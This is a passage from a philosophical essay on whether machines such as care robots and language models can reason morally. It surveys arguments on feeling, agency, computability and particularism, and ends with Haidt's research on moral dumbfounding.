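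In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagined two men who help others without feeling sympathy. One is so deep in grief that other people's troubles no longer touch him, but he helps them because he ought to. The other is cold by temperament and does good from duty alone. Kant thought this showed that their conduct had moral worth. If he was right, acting morally does not require sympathy. But both men have feelings. The first is grieving, and Kant suggested that the second might be indifferent to other people's sufferings because he bears his own so patiently.

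Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally, so empathy cannot be necessary for moral judgement. Later writers distinguished two kinds of empathy: working out what someone feels and sharing the feeling. On their account, many autistic people are poor at the first and good at the second, while psychopaths are the reverse. Elisa Aaltola took this as evidence that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler is not persuaded, because psychopaths' other failings could explain their behaviour. But the distinction removes much of the support that autism seemed to give Kennett's argument.

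A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, but it would be very odd to say that they cannot understand why it is wrong to burn someone. Their case counts against the idea that one must have felt a particular kind of pain to understand what it is to inflict it. It does not count against Véliz's more careful view, because these people have still been frightened, lonely and disappointed. Every human example involves someone who lacks only one or a few feelings, so we cannot learn from it what a being with no feelings could understand.

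### Judging by appearances

In a 2010 reply to arguments of this kind, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepted that robots had no consciousness or feelings, and that a robot that merely followed rules might be dangerous in the way a psychopath is. But he thought engineers might one day build robots that learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He argued that this was less troubling than it sounded because human morality also relies on appearances. A frightened patient judges a kind nurse by the nurse's face, voice and conduct, without first establishing that the nurse has an inner life, and people judge one another in the same way.

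This seems right as a description of how we live with one another, and it is a problem for anyone who demands proof of feeling from a machine but never from a colleague. It does not show that morality is only a matter of appearances, and Coeckelbergh called his imagined robots only "quasi-moral". We also have evidence about other people beyond their behaviour. The nurse has a brain like the patient's and also grew up among people, so it is reasonable to suppose that her kind words have the same sort of cause as the patient's own would have.

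That supposition is least safe with language models. They learn from writing that contains a great many descriptions of grief, guilt and compassion, so a model would produce convincing expressions of remorse whether or not it felt anything. Those expressions are therefore very poor evidence of feeling. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to perceive a mind in such text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They recall that Descartes thought the apt use of words in all sorts of circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently, hardly any machine could seriously test that idea. Freire and colleagues claim only that human-like language is not enough to justify attributing mental states to a language model, not that doing so is always a mistake.

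If moral reasoning requires consciousness, then behavioural evidence cannot decide whether a machine reasons morally, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. A philosophical zombie, for example, has no consciousness but by definition passes every behavioural test that a person would pass. Someone who accepts the requirement could therefore consistently deny that a language model reasons morally, however good its moral advice became. Examining the machine's internal processes would help only if we knew which processes are conscious, and theories of consciousness give conflicting answers. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient, and Semler puts it on anyone who claims that moral agents have to be. Both could be right, in which case we should assume for now that the care robot feels nothing, without assuming that this prevents it from reasoning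 morally.

The demands for understanding and for reasons are easier to investigate if they do not include feeling. According to a list that Semler borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills, people who understand why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Researchers can give a machine tasks of this sort, and they can change the facts about the woman's medicine to see whether the robot still calls the doctor. A critic who thinks that understanding must include feeling will say that such tests do not measure understanding, but will have to say what would count as passing.

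## The case that moral agency comes in degrees and needs no mind

Himma and Véliz hold that nothing can be a moral agent without consciousness, so they cannot call the care robot one unless they first decide that it feels something. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set that question aside and defended a "mind-less morality", on which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen added that machines could be more or less capable of dealing with moral matters, and thought the interesting ones would fall somewhere between a cash machine and a person. If they are right, the robot may do something between merely calculating and reasoning morally as we do.

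### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders thought that people often argue about agency at cross purposes because they don't say which features they are looking at. Their example is an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine isn't the original one. Carole, an economist, says it has a stable market value. They are probably talking about a car, and all three may be right although their descriptions have nothing in common. Each is using a different *level of abstraction*, which is a set of features that an observer attends to, together with the values each feature can take.

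On this account, whether something is an agent also depends on the level at which one describes it. At that level it must meet three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside.
- *Adaptability*: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads, learned to play noughts and crosses, and it illustrates why the level matters. It had a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each of Menace's moves by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss the operator removed a bead for each move Menace had made, and after a draw or a win added extra ones, so that Menace eventually stopped losing.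 Someone who watches a whole tournament, rather than a single game, can tell that Menace learns, and at that level it meets all three criteria. But someone who also knows what is in the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. The rules never change, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

The result is much the same for the care robot. It is interactive, because it speaks to the woman and responds to her refusal. It is autonomous, because its estimate of the danger rises as the hours pass, even if nobody speaks to it, until it calls the doctor. Suppose it also learns to wait a little longer each time the doctor tells it that the last call was unnecessary. It is then an agent at the woman's level, because she will see its habits change over several months, but not at the level of the engineer who wrote the program, who sees one unchanging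 rule for adjusting the delay.

The criteria give an odd result for the three robots in the first section. The third, which weighed harm against the woman's right to decide, seemed the best candidate for moral reasoning, but it fails the test of adaptability if nothing can change its weights. The robot that counts refusals passes that test if complaints from the doctor can raise its limit from three to four. So the criteria do not measure how close a machine comes to reasoning morally, and a machine could meet all of them while ignoring everything that matters to the patient.

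It is also odd that a robot should stop being an agent when somebody learns more about it. Floridi denies that the choice of level of abstraction is arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and he thinks the user's level is the appropriate one for software whose code the user cannot see. But then a manufacturer could turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing its code, without changing how it works.

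### Good and evil without blame

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, make flexible decisions on their own, and revise their methods based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the reader can't tell which from the description. Anyone who thinks only the human is a moral agent has to name something the description leaves out.

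They judge such agents by calculating a number from the features observed at the chosen level and comparing it with a threshold set in advance. An agent is morally good if all its actions keep the number within the threshold, and evil if any action pushes it over. For a spam filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the care robot, it could be the number of needless calls in a month plus five for each missed emergency. If the threshold is four, a robot that makes three needless calls is good, and a robot that misses one emergency is evil, even if it makes no other mistakes.

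This leaves people the same work as Bentham's arithmetic did, and Floridi accepts that setting the threshold takes human ethical judgement. The threshold applies only to a machine's moral outputs, regardless of how the machine produced them.

Floridi and Sanders argue that an evil machine does not deserve blame, because they separate *accountability* from *responsibility*. An agent is accountable for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action. To be responsible as well, and so deserve praise or blame, it needs the right intentions. On their view, a search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving lives but not responsible, because to the dog it is all a game. Oedipus is likewise accountable but not responsible for killing his father and marrying his mother, because he tried hard to avoid both. If a machine does harm, we can modify, disconnect or delete it without punishing it,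 roughly as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

"Accountable" has an unusual meaning here. We normally hold people accountable by asking them to explain themselves, which we can't do with a dog. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats being accountable and being morally responsible as the same thing, and as part of the concept of a moral agent, so a moral agent that is never responsible for anything would be a contradiction. But if "accountable" only means "the source of", much of this disagreement is about words. Himma could agree that the robot caused the harm, and Floridi and Sanders could agree that nobody should scold it.

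### Autonomy and sensitivity

Floridi and Sanders offer a test for whether something is a moral agent, but no way of comparing two machines that both pass. Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales, one for autonomy (how much a machine does without direct human control) and one for sensitivity to moral considerations. A machine that is low on both has only *operational morality*. For example, a gun with a childproof catch is safer because its designers thought about children, but the gun itself has no sensitivity to moral considerations. Full moral agents are high on both scales. In between is *functional morality*, a large region in which machines can assess and respond to some of the morally important features of what they do.

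A machine can have a lot of autonomy but little sensitivity to moral considerations, or the reverse. An autopilot flies an airliner for hours with little supervision, but it responds to hardly any moral considerations beyond those its designers built into its limits. MedEthEx, by contrast, took account of three moral duties but could only give advice. The danger comes mostly from machines whose autonomy exceeds their sensitivity. A robot with very little sensitivity is much less worrying if it can only send a report.

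This is why Wallach and Allen wanted engineers to work on sensitivity. In 2006 Allen and colleagues had made the same case by comparing autonomous systems to a toaster. Nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, though its designers may be at fault. An autonomous system that does harm out of ignorance may be just as blameless, but it can still hurt people. Allen and colleagues concluded that such a system must recognise the harm it could do and choose its actions accordingly.

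Wallach and Allen described two ways to build such a machine. In a *top-down* design, engineers start from an ethical theory or a list of duties and write a program that applies it, as JEREMY applied utilitarianism. In a *bottom-up* design, engineers supply no theory, and the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples, rewards or trial and error, as Guarini's network did. Not every program fits one of these descriptions. Cave and colleagues class the Andersons' healthcare robot as bottom-up because it inferred its rule from examples, but people had already told it which duties to consider.

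Each approach has a weakness that the other can partly correct. Allen said in an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* that there isn't enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. Moral agents therefore need dispositions to react acceptably without working out every consequence. But a machine with only learned reactions has no principle for criticising them. So Wallach and Allen favoured *hybrid* designs, which combine the two approaches. They thought Aristotle's virtues might be a good model, since people acquire virtues through habit and can also reason about them.

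*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Vivek Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, describes a more recent hybrid proposal by Nallur. It combines quick reactions for emergencies with slower reasoning for when there is time. It also lets a machine use several ethical principles and, when they conflict, follow the one that the people affected have said they prefer for that sort of case. One application is a telepresence robot, which follows an old woman with a camera and a screen so that relatives or carers can be "present" from elsewhere. If she goes into her bedroom, her carers' need to see her conflicts with her privacy, and a robot that maximises welfare may keep the camera on where one that respects rights would switch it off. Asking people what they prefer is sensible, but the old woman and her carers may prefer different principles. The robot then needs another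 principle to decide whose preference counts, which may be the hardest moral question in the case.

### The people behind the robot

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson rejects both positions in the debate, that computers are moral agents and that they are morally neutral.

Johnson's first argument uses a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause it to do something that affects somebody it can help or harm. She grants that computers meet most of these conditions, since their internal states cause outward behaviour that can hurt people. But she thinks they lack mental states, above all the intention to act. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible, and each has a gun, but only John shoots. Johnson says that John has an "intending to act" that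 Jack lacks, and that it comes from John's freedom.

She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computers also behave in ways that their programmers cannot predict, and she says we cannot know whether their unpredictability is like ours in the respect that matters morally. That seems right, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents, because it means we cannot know that they lack the relevant kind of freedom.

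Johnson's other argument does not rely on freedom. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Nobody meant to kill that child, and nobody was operating the mine. But the death differs from one in a rockfall because somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure and somebody buried it in that field. Johnson says that the designer, the user and the artefact act together. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns better ways of getting in. Its makers may not know exactly what it is doing, but it learns as they programmed it to, so their ignorance only means that they took a risk. She calls such things moral entities, which are part of human moral action without being agents themselves. Brey (2014) has a similar category of "moral factors", and expects that even future robots with some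 capacity for moral deliberation will probably lack important features of human agents.

Johnson is surely right that the care robot's behaviour traces back to people. Engineers chose how it estimates harm, the doctor entered the figures for the drug, and perhaps a daughter put it in her mother's kitchen. But this does not show that the robot is not an agent. We can often trace an adult's conduct back to parents and teachers, and we don't conclude that the adult is a component in the parents' and teachers' actions. Johnson could answer that parents do not design their children to perform a function. This is a real difference, but it concerns how the child and the robot came to exist, and she would have to explain why their origins matter more than what each can do now.

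The strength of her position is practical. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) objected directly to Floridi and Sanders, worrying that a level of abstraction that includes only the machine's behaviour hides the people who built and deployed it. Suppose the robot fails to call anyone one night, the woman dies, and the manufacturer announces that the robot was the accountable agent. This may be true in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but the family will very likely hear it as a denial that the company is to blame.

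One can reply that accountability is not a fixed quantity, so assigning some to the machine does not reduce anyone else's share. This fits the way people make software. Large teams write it, managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers', and much of it relies on ready-made components that nobody on the team wrote. A search for the one guilty person may fail because there isn't one, and meanwhile someone has to stop the machine from repeating the harm. But Floridi also counts it as an advantage of his view that we can stop looking for a responsible individual when something evil happens, which is exactly what Johnson and Miller fear. His reason is that the source of the evil may not be a person.

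A better reply uses Floridi and Sanders's method against their conclusion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) distinguishes the level at which a user sees a machine from the level at which its designer sees it, and holds that the designer remains responsible even for an agent that can change its own programming. The woman may have to treat her robot as an agent because she can observe only its behaviour. The manufacturer can observe much more, so it cannot excuse itself by adopting her point of view.

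### Does anyone need such machines?

Even if talk of machine agency does no harm, it is not a reason to build moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) identify six reasons that machine ethicists have offered, and think all six lack support. They argue that the development of commercially available moral machines should stop until machine ethicists give better reasons.

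One of the six is that such machines are inevitable, because robots are already entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in an old people's home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their best example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do.

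They treat harm and complexity similarly. Lawn mowers can hurt people, and the solution was to put a guard over the blades. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next, but this hardly matters because it can only play Go. In their view, engineers can make machines safer or restrict where people use them, and calling a safe machine "moral" reduces ethics to safety.

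Allen and colleagues told a story in support of machine ethics that fits this criticism rather well. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card until he needed fuel near the Pacific coast. The company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked the card. He telephoned the company, which removed the block after someone listened to his explanation. Allen and colleagues then asked how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. But Allen had needed a person with the authority to overrule the computer, and the company provided one.

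Other philosophers have since replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in detail and concluded that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. One plausible reason, suggested by Cave and colleagues, is that the ability to reason about ethics may help a machine behave acceptably. For example, a healthcare robot might treat people better if it could work out whether another reminder would be too paternalistic or just appropriate care.

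The example of the refused medicine supports them up to a point. A guard makes a mower safe without stopping it from cutting grass, but the care robot has no equivalent, because calling the doctor intrudes on the woman and keeping quiet may harm her. Its designers could still avoid giving it a moral role by having it report every refusal to a nurse, who would then decide what to do. This would reduce the woman's privacy, and it would only work if a nurse had time to read the reports. Whether anyone needs a robot that can judge refusals for itself therefore depends partly on how many nurses there are, which makes such robots useful in some places but not inevitable.

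### What comes in degrees

Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind, and they never claimed to have shown that machines can reason morally. They wanted to defer the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and find ways to make machines act as if they were moral agents. The graded view therefore began partly as a way to get on with the engineering while that question stayed open.

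Whether the scale also helps to answer the question depends on what full moral agents are supposed to have that other machines lack. If it is consciousness, moving up the scale doesn't bring a machine closer to it. A robot could go from taking account of ten moral considerations to a hundred, and Véliz could say that it was no nearer to being a moral agent. For her, the distinction between computing and moral reasoning is as sharp as before, and Wallach and Allen have only moved it to the top of the scale. The fact that children become moral agents gradually doesn't answer this objection, because a four-year-old already has some of what an adult has. She minds when her brother cries, even if she won't share her toys with him. A machine with functional morality might have none of this.

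But suppose that reasoning morally means responding to the considerations that make an act right, which can be done to a greater or lesser degree. A robot that detects that the tablets have changed colour responds to more of these considerations than one that only tracks the hours, and a robot that can also distinguish a considered refusal from a frightened one responds to more still. There is no point at which a robot stops calculating and starts reasoning, so on this account the graded view does remove the distinction between the two.

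It would still be hard to place a given robot on the second scale. A robot that calls after the third refusal will often call when the danger is serious, because a patient who has refused three times has usually missed three doses. The robot is responding to the refusals, which tend to accompany danger, but from the outside this can look just like concern for her safety. Nallur and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a formal property that defines Moor's kinds of agent, let alone one everybody accepts, and sensitivity to moral considerations seems no easier to define. Autonomy is much easier to measure, since one can list the actions a machine takes without asking anybody. A hospital can therefore say fairly exactly how much it allows its robots to do, but it has much rougher evidence of what they take into account.

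## Can moral judgement be turned into a procedure?

Some critics of machine ethics think that no machine could be given good moral judgement, because ethics is "not computable". The phrase can mean at least four things:

- *No algorithm is known.* Nobody has a step-by-step method that settles every moral question.
- *Moral questions are undecidable.* No program could give the right answer in every case, however long it ran.
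- *Moral questions are intractable.* A program could find the right answers, but it would take far too long.
- *Moral judgement is uncodifiable.* No finite list of principles captures what a good judge knows.

Any of these can be true when others are false. The best moves in chess are computable, because a program could in principle follow every line of play to its end, and programmers know how to write that program. But no computer could finish the search, and no list of maxims makes anyone a grandmaster. An answer can also be computable even if nobody knows how to compute it. Suppose a hospital records every refused treatment on a form with a hundred yes-or-no questions, and the answers always determine the right thing to do. The form can be filled in only finitely many ways, so some finite table pairs each of them with the right act. A program could in principle look up the right act in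 that table, but nobody knows how to write the table.

### Deciding well without an algorithm

In 2007, Moor considered the objection that a computer would need an algorithm to do ethics, citing his 1995 article "Is Ethics Computable?" He was willing to assume that no algorithm tells us exactly what to do in every situation. But he argued that people sometimes act well without one, so they must have some other way of doing it, and he asked why a robot couldn't have a similar procedure. He added that computers can often produce acceptable answers even when there is no algorithm for finding the best one.

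Computer scientists would also call such a procedure an algorithm, because the machine follows definite steps even though they aren't guaranteed to lead to the right answer. The lack of a perfect method is therefore a weak objection to moral machines, since it would apply equally to moral people.

Moor's reply assumes that a machine can imitate whatever people do instead of following an algorithm. People know without an algorithm when they are in pain, but it doesn't follow that a robot could find out in a similar way whether *it* was in pain. Someone who agrees with Véliz will say that moral judgement depends on feeling in much the same way. So the reply doesn't show that a robot could judge well, but it does show that critics have to name something in human judgement that a machine couldn't copy, not just point to the missing algorithm.

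### What the halting problem rules out

Programs sometimes get stuck and run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose a program called Checker could always correctly determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Checker could then be used to build another program, Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary stops. Now suppose Contrary is given its own text. If it stops, Checker's answer must have been no, which was wrong. If it loops forever, Checker's answer must have been yes, which was also wrong. So Checker cannot always be correct.

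*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from this result that machines cannot be moral. It treats a machine's moral reasoning as the running of a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof. Turing machines cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search forever, so a machine facing a moral question may never reach a decision. The paper gives the example of a military drone that might never decide, and assumes that a human operator always would. It also compares the significance of the halting problem to that of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

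But Turing's proof rules out only a single method that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. We can still know that many particular programs always stop. MedEthEx's four clauses show that it stops after at most a few dozen comparisons, whatever scores the health worker enters. An engineer who worries that a drone will never reach a decision can give it a time limit and a safe default, such as holding fire. The paper grants that some of the drone's decisions are computable.

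The argument also assumes, without proof, that the human operator would always reach a decision. Operators do stop deliberating when they get tired or events force them to act, but a timer can end the drone's deliberation in the same way. If the claim is that operators always find the *right* answer, there is no reason to believe it. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve the halting problem in general either. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem stops only if it finds one, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never will. In 1900, an operator whose decision depended on whether that program would stop could not have settled the question any better than a machine.

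Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a more careful case. An engineer of doubtful character delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with its source code, but she may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a train onto a track where people are working. A robot must keep her in custody if the software is malicious and release her if it is not. The code determines which act is right, yet no program can give the right answer for every piece of software she might have written. The robot could test one sequence of signals after another and would eventually detect malicious code, but if the code were harmless, it would go on testing forever and never release her.

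In this case a right act exists, but no machine can reliably find it. The moral part of the question is easy, since the robot should release her if the code is safe. The only difficulty is finding out what the software will do. A chef's decision would be undecidable in a similar way if the chef had to serve the soup only when a certain program would run forever. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could do better, and they acknowledge that their result is for the worst case.

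Henry Rice published a related theorem in 1953. It implies that no general method can determine from a program's text whether what the program computes meets a given standard, unless every program meets the standard or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the usual proof, which attaches acceptable behaviour to the end of a program that may never stop. The combined program behaves acceptably only if the first part stops, so anyone who could always tell whether a program behaves acceptably could solve the halting problem.

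This limits what inspectors can do, but a program can still meet a moral standard even if no general method could confirm that it does. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They conclude that designers should build guarantees that a system is aligned and always stops into it from the start, rather than try to add alignment to a finished model.

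### Too many possibilities

A correct answer about how to treat a patient is useless if it arrives after the patient has died. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined how much computation various moral theories demand. He begins with the example of choosing the best possible salad from a salad bar. Ingredients that taste delicious separately can be disgusting together, so the chooser has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining one a second would take about 34 years.

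A utilitarian who can combine several acts has the same problem, even if an oracle could tell her at once how good the results of any plan would be. If she can perform each of *n* acts at most once, she has 2ⁿ − 1 plans to compare. The order can matter too, since ringing a patient's daughter before ringing the doctor may turn out differently from ringing her afterwards. Four acts then make 64 plans instead of 15. Twenty acts make about a million plans if order doesn't matter, and a computer checking a billion plans a second could compare them in about a thousandth of a second. If order does matter, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans, and the same computer would need about 210 years.

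Nobody has such an oracle. Working out exact probabilities from a large web of causes is intractable in general, and choosing the best policy for an unlimited future is undecidable when one can observe only part of the situation. Following rules instead of calculating consequences doesn't avoid the problem. In many of the logics a designer might use for moral rules, checking whether statements are consistent takes too long, and in one logic of action and obligation it is undecidable. Stenseke describes a deontic logic in which the check is fast enough, but it can express relatively little. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

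Machines that choose well, though not perfectly, remain possible. Intractability concerns how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, so small problems can still be solved. A care robot with four possible acts, for example, has only 64 plans to compare. A program that accepts a good plan instead of the best one can often finish quickly, although Stenseke reports that even approximate answers are intractable for some of these problems.

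People cannot examine 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans either. Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis holds that human moral thinking has the same kind of limits. If a moral theory is supposed to guide action, it should not demand calculations that its followers could never finish. On this view, the results count against the theories as methods for making decisions, for people as well as machines. A utilitarian can reply that the theory defines which act is right and was never meant as a method for finding it. Hale (2019) points out in an undergraduate thesis, *Ethics in Computing*, that the expected value does not exist for some probability distributions, so a utilitarian who wants to maximise it may sometimes have no answer to find.

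### Judgement without principles

The mathematical limits give human beings no advantage over machines. The claim that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a set of rules is a more serious problem for machines, because the philosophers who make it think that good human judges judge well without one.

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that moral judgement cannot be fully captured in rules. A kind person reliably notices what kindness requires, and McDowell regarded this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. He thought that however carefully someone wrote this knowledge down as rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would seem wrong, even to the person who wrote them.

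Some philosophers reply that a judgement cannot be rational unless it applies a rule. McDowell answered them with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. When he reaches 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and sincerely believes he is continuing in the same way. If we explain the rule again, he may misunderstand the explanation too. So even in arithmetic, knowing how to continue takes more than having a rule. McDowell thought it was a prejudice to demand from ethics a foundation that arithmetic doesn't have.

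The example gives a critic of machines little help. A calculator takes no part in human life, but it gives 1,002 after 1,000 every time. A machine can match people's results without whatever they need to understand adding two. Still, the calculator's engineers had a formula to build in, and if McDowell is right, there is no such formula for kindness.

Jonathan Dancy has a different reason for doubting principles. His form of particularism holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. A crowd's enjoyment is a reason to hold a concert, but it makes a public hanging worse. JEREMY could not represent this, because it always counted pleasure in favour of an act. MedEthEx had a similar limitation, since inferring most of its answers was safe only if its three duties never switched between counting for an act and counting against it.

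But a program can easily count the same feature in favour of one act and against another. One line of code can subtract pleasure from an act's score if it is pleasure in someone's suffering, and add it otherwise. Enjoying a tragedy at the theatre is an exception to that exception, because nobody thinks the audience's enjoyment makes the performance worse. A program can include that too. To show that moral judgement cannot be codified, a particularist must also show that the exceptions never run out. Examples alone cannot show this, because a longer list of rules could cover any finite number of them.

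### What learning changes

Nobody has to write such a list for a neural network. Guarini's network classified killings without being given a rule, and Moor thought that a robot might acquire ethical insights in this way. A trained network still follows a definite procedure, mostly multiplying and adding numbers, so its verdicts are computable even though it may be impossible to write down a readable set of principles that would give the same verdicts.

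The numbers are themselves a finite code, which the computer applies without judgement, but in that sense everything a computer does is codified. The argument therefore depends on what McDowell's followers mean by "uncodifiable". If they mean that nobody can state what a kind person knows in principles that other people could apply mechanically, they may well be right, but it doesn't follow that a machine could not match her verdicts. If they mean that no finite specification of any kind would match them, a machine could not do it either, at least over an unlimited range of cases. But this is a far stronger claim, and the failure of every code that people have tried to write is poor evidence for it. To support it, they would have to show that a kind person's brain does something no computation could match.

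Stenseke explains that learning is also limited by the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every possible task. Suppose a program predicts sun or rain for each of three days. Any method gets half of its predictions wrong on average across the eight possible sequences of weather. It can do better only if the weather follows some pattern that suits the method.

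MedEthEx illustrates the same point. Its four training verdicts alone gave no reason to prefer any of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways of answering the other fourteen cases. Only three of these remain if each duty always counts in the same direction, but particularists reject that assumption. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's observation that people who build a learning machine must decide beforehand which things it will treat as similar. Stenseke thinks justifying such assumptions is a harder problem for moral learning than the computation.

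A particularist can therefore accept that a network has learned a pattern but doubt that the pattern will hold in cases unlike those in its training data. Suppose the care robot learned from thousands of refusals in which a patient's willingness to take her medicine was always a good sign. One week the woman stops refusing. She asks for each dose early, carries it to her bedroom and promises to swallow it later. A good nurse would worry that she was saving the tablets to take them all at once. Her willingness is now a warning sign, but a network trained on no such cases may treat it as reassuring.

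This is a serious practical worry, but people also learn from a limited number of cases. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that if right acts had no pattern in common, nobody could learn from examples to recognise new ones. Since people can, a particularist has to explain why a network could not learn whatever they learn. The nurse may never have met a patient who hoarded tablets, but she knows something about despair from the rest of her life, so the robot's training may simply have been too narrow. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that designers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, attending to both the moral and the non-moral aspects of the human practices in which the machines will work. A robot that had learned about more of life than refused medicine might recognise the danger.

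Experiments could help to decide between the two sides. Researchers would need cases in which a familiar consideration counts in the opposite way from usual, and would have to write them after the network's training so that it could not have seen them. Experienced people should agree about the cases without consulting one another. Each case would also need to be paired with a similar one in which the consideration counts in the usual way, such as a woman asking for her tablets early because she will be out all day. If the network distinguished the paired cases as well as people did, and kept doing so as the cases became stranger, it would be hard to maintain that moral judgement involves something no learned pattern can capture. If it kept missing reversals that people noticed at once, and still failed on newer cases after more training, the particularist would have strong evidence that people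 were relying on something the network had not learned, though not that no machine could learn it.

McDowell's claim about codes could still be true even if a network passed every test of this kind. To refute the claim, someone would have to turn what the network had learned into a list of principles that people could read, and people who applied the list mechanically to new cases would have to reach the same verdicts as a good judge.

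## Do human beings meet the standard set for machines?

A critic who says that the care robot merely computes while a nurse reasons is making a claim about nurses as well as robots. Some psychologists who have studied how people reach moral verdicts think that reasoning usually plays little part.

### Verdicts before reasons

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong and then start looking for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the two used contraception. They say that the two will be hurt, although no harm comes to them in the story. Many end up saying something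 like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

Haidt and his colleagues called this state moral dumbfounding. The evidence came from interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia, which *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported. An experimenter played devil's advocate, pointing out that nobody had been harmed and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. The share of students who thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose only from 20% to 32% during the interview, although the others had apparently run out of arguments.

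In Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, a moral judgement usually starts as an intuition, a verdict that appears in the mind with a feeling of approval or disapproval. Reasoning comes later, when somebody asks for a justification. Haidt defines moral reasoning narrowly, as conscious, effortful, step-by-step thinking to reach a verdict. He thinks we act more like lawyers building a case for a client, though we believe we are weighing the evidence like judges.

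He supported this with research on other kinds of explanation. In a 1966 experiment, people took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly produced the same symptoms as a shock. Those who had taken the pill put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their palpitations. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The others invented explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a teenager.

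Haidt accepted that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment against their first intuition, or change their minds after imagining themselves in someone else's place. He thought both were uncommon, and that arguments with other people change our minds more often, mainly by prompting new intuitions.

Haidt also described reasoning as transferable to any rule-following machine, and intuition as dependent on a particular brain and body. If he is right, MedEthEx did the reasoning that people mostly do after they have made up their minds, and lacked the intuition that gives them their verdicts. This is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint that machines can produce verdicts but cannot reason. Yet Haidt also called intuition a kind of pattern matching, which is a fair description of what Guarini's neural network did.

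### Did the students have reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons, which the interview had discouraged them from giving. In their first study, 24 undergraduates rated how believable they found the story's assurances, from 0 to 100. They found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

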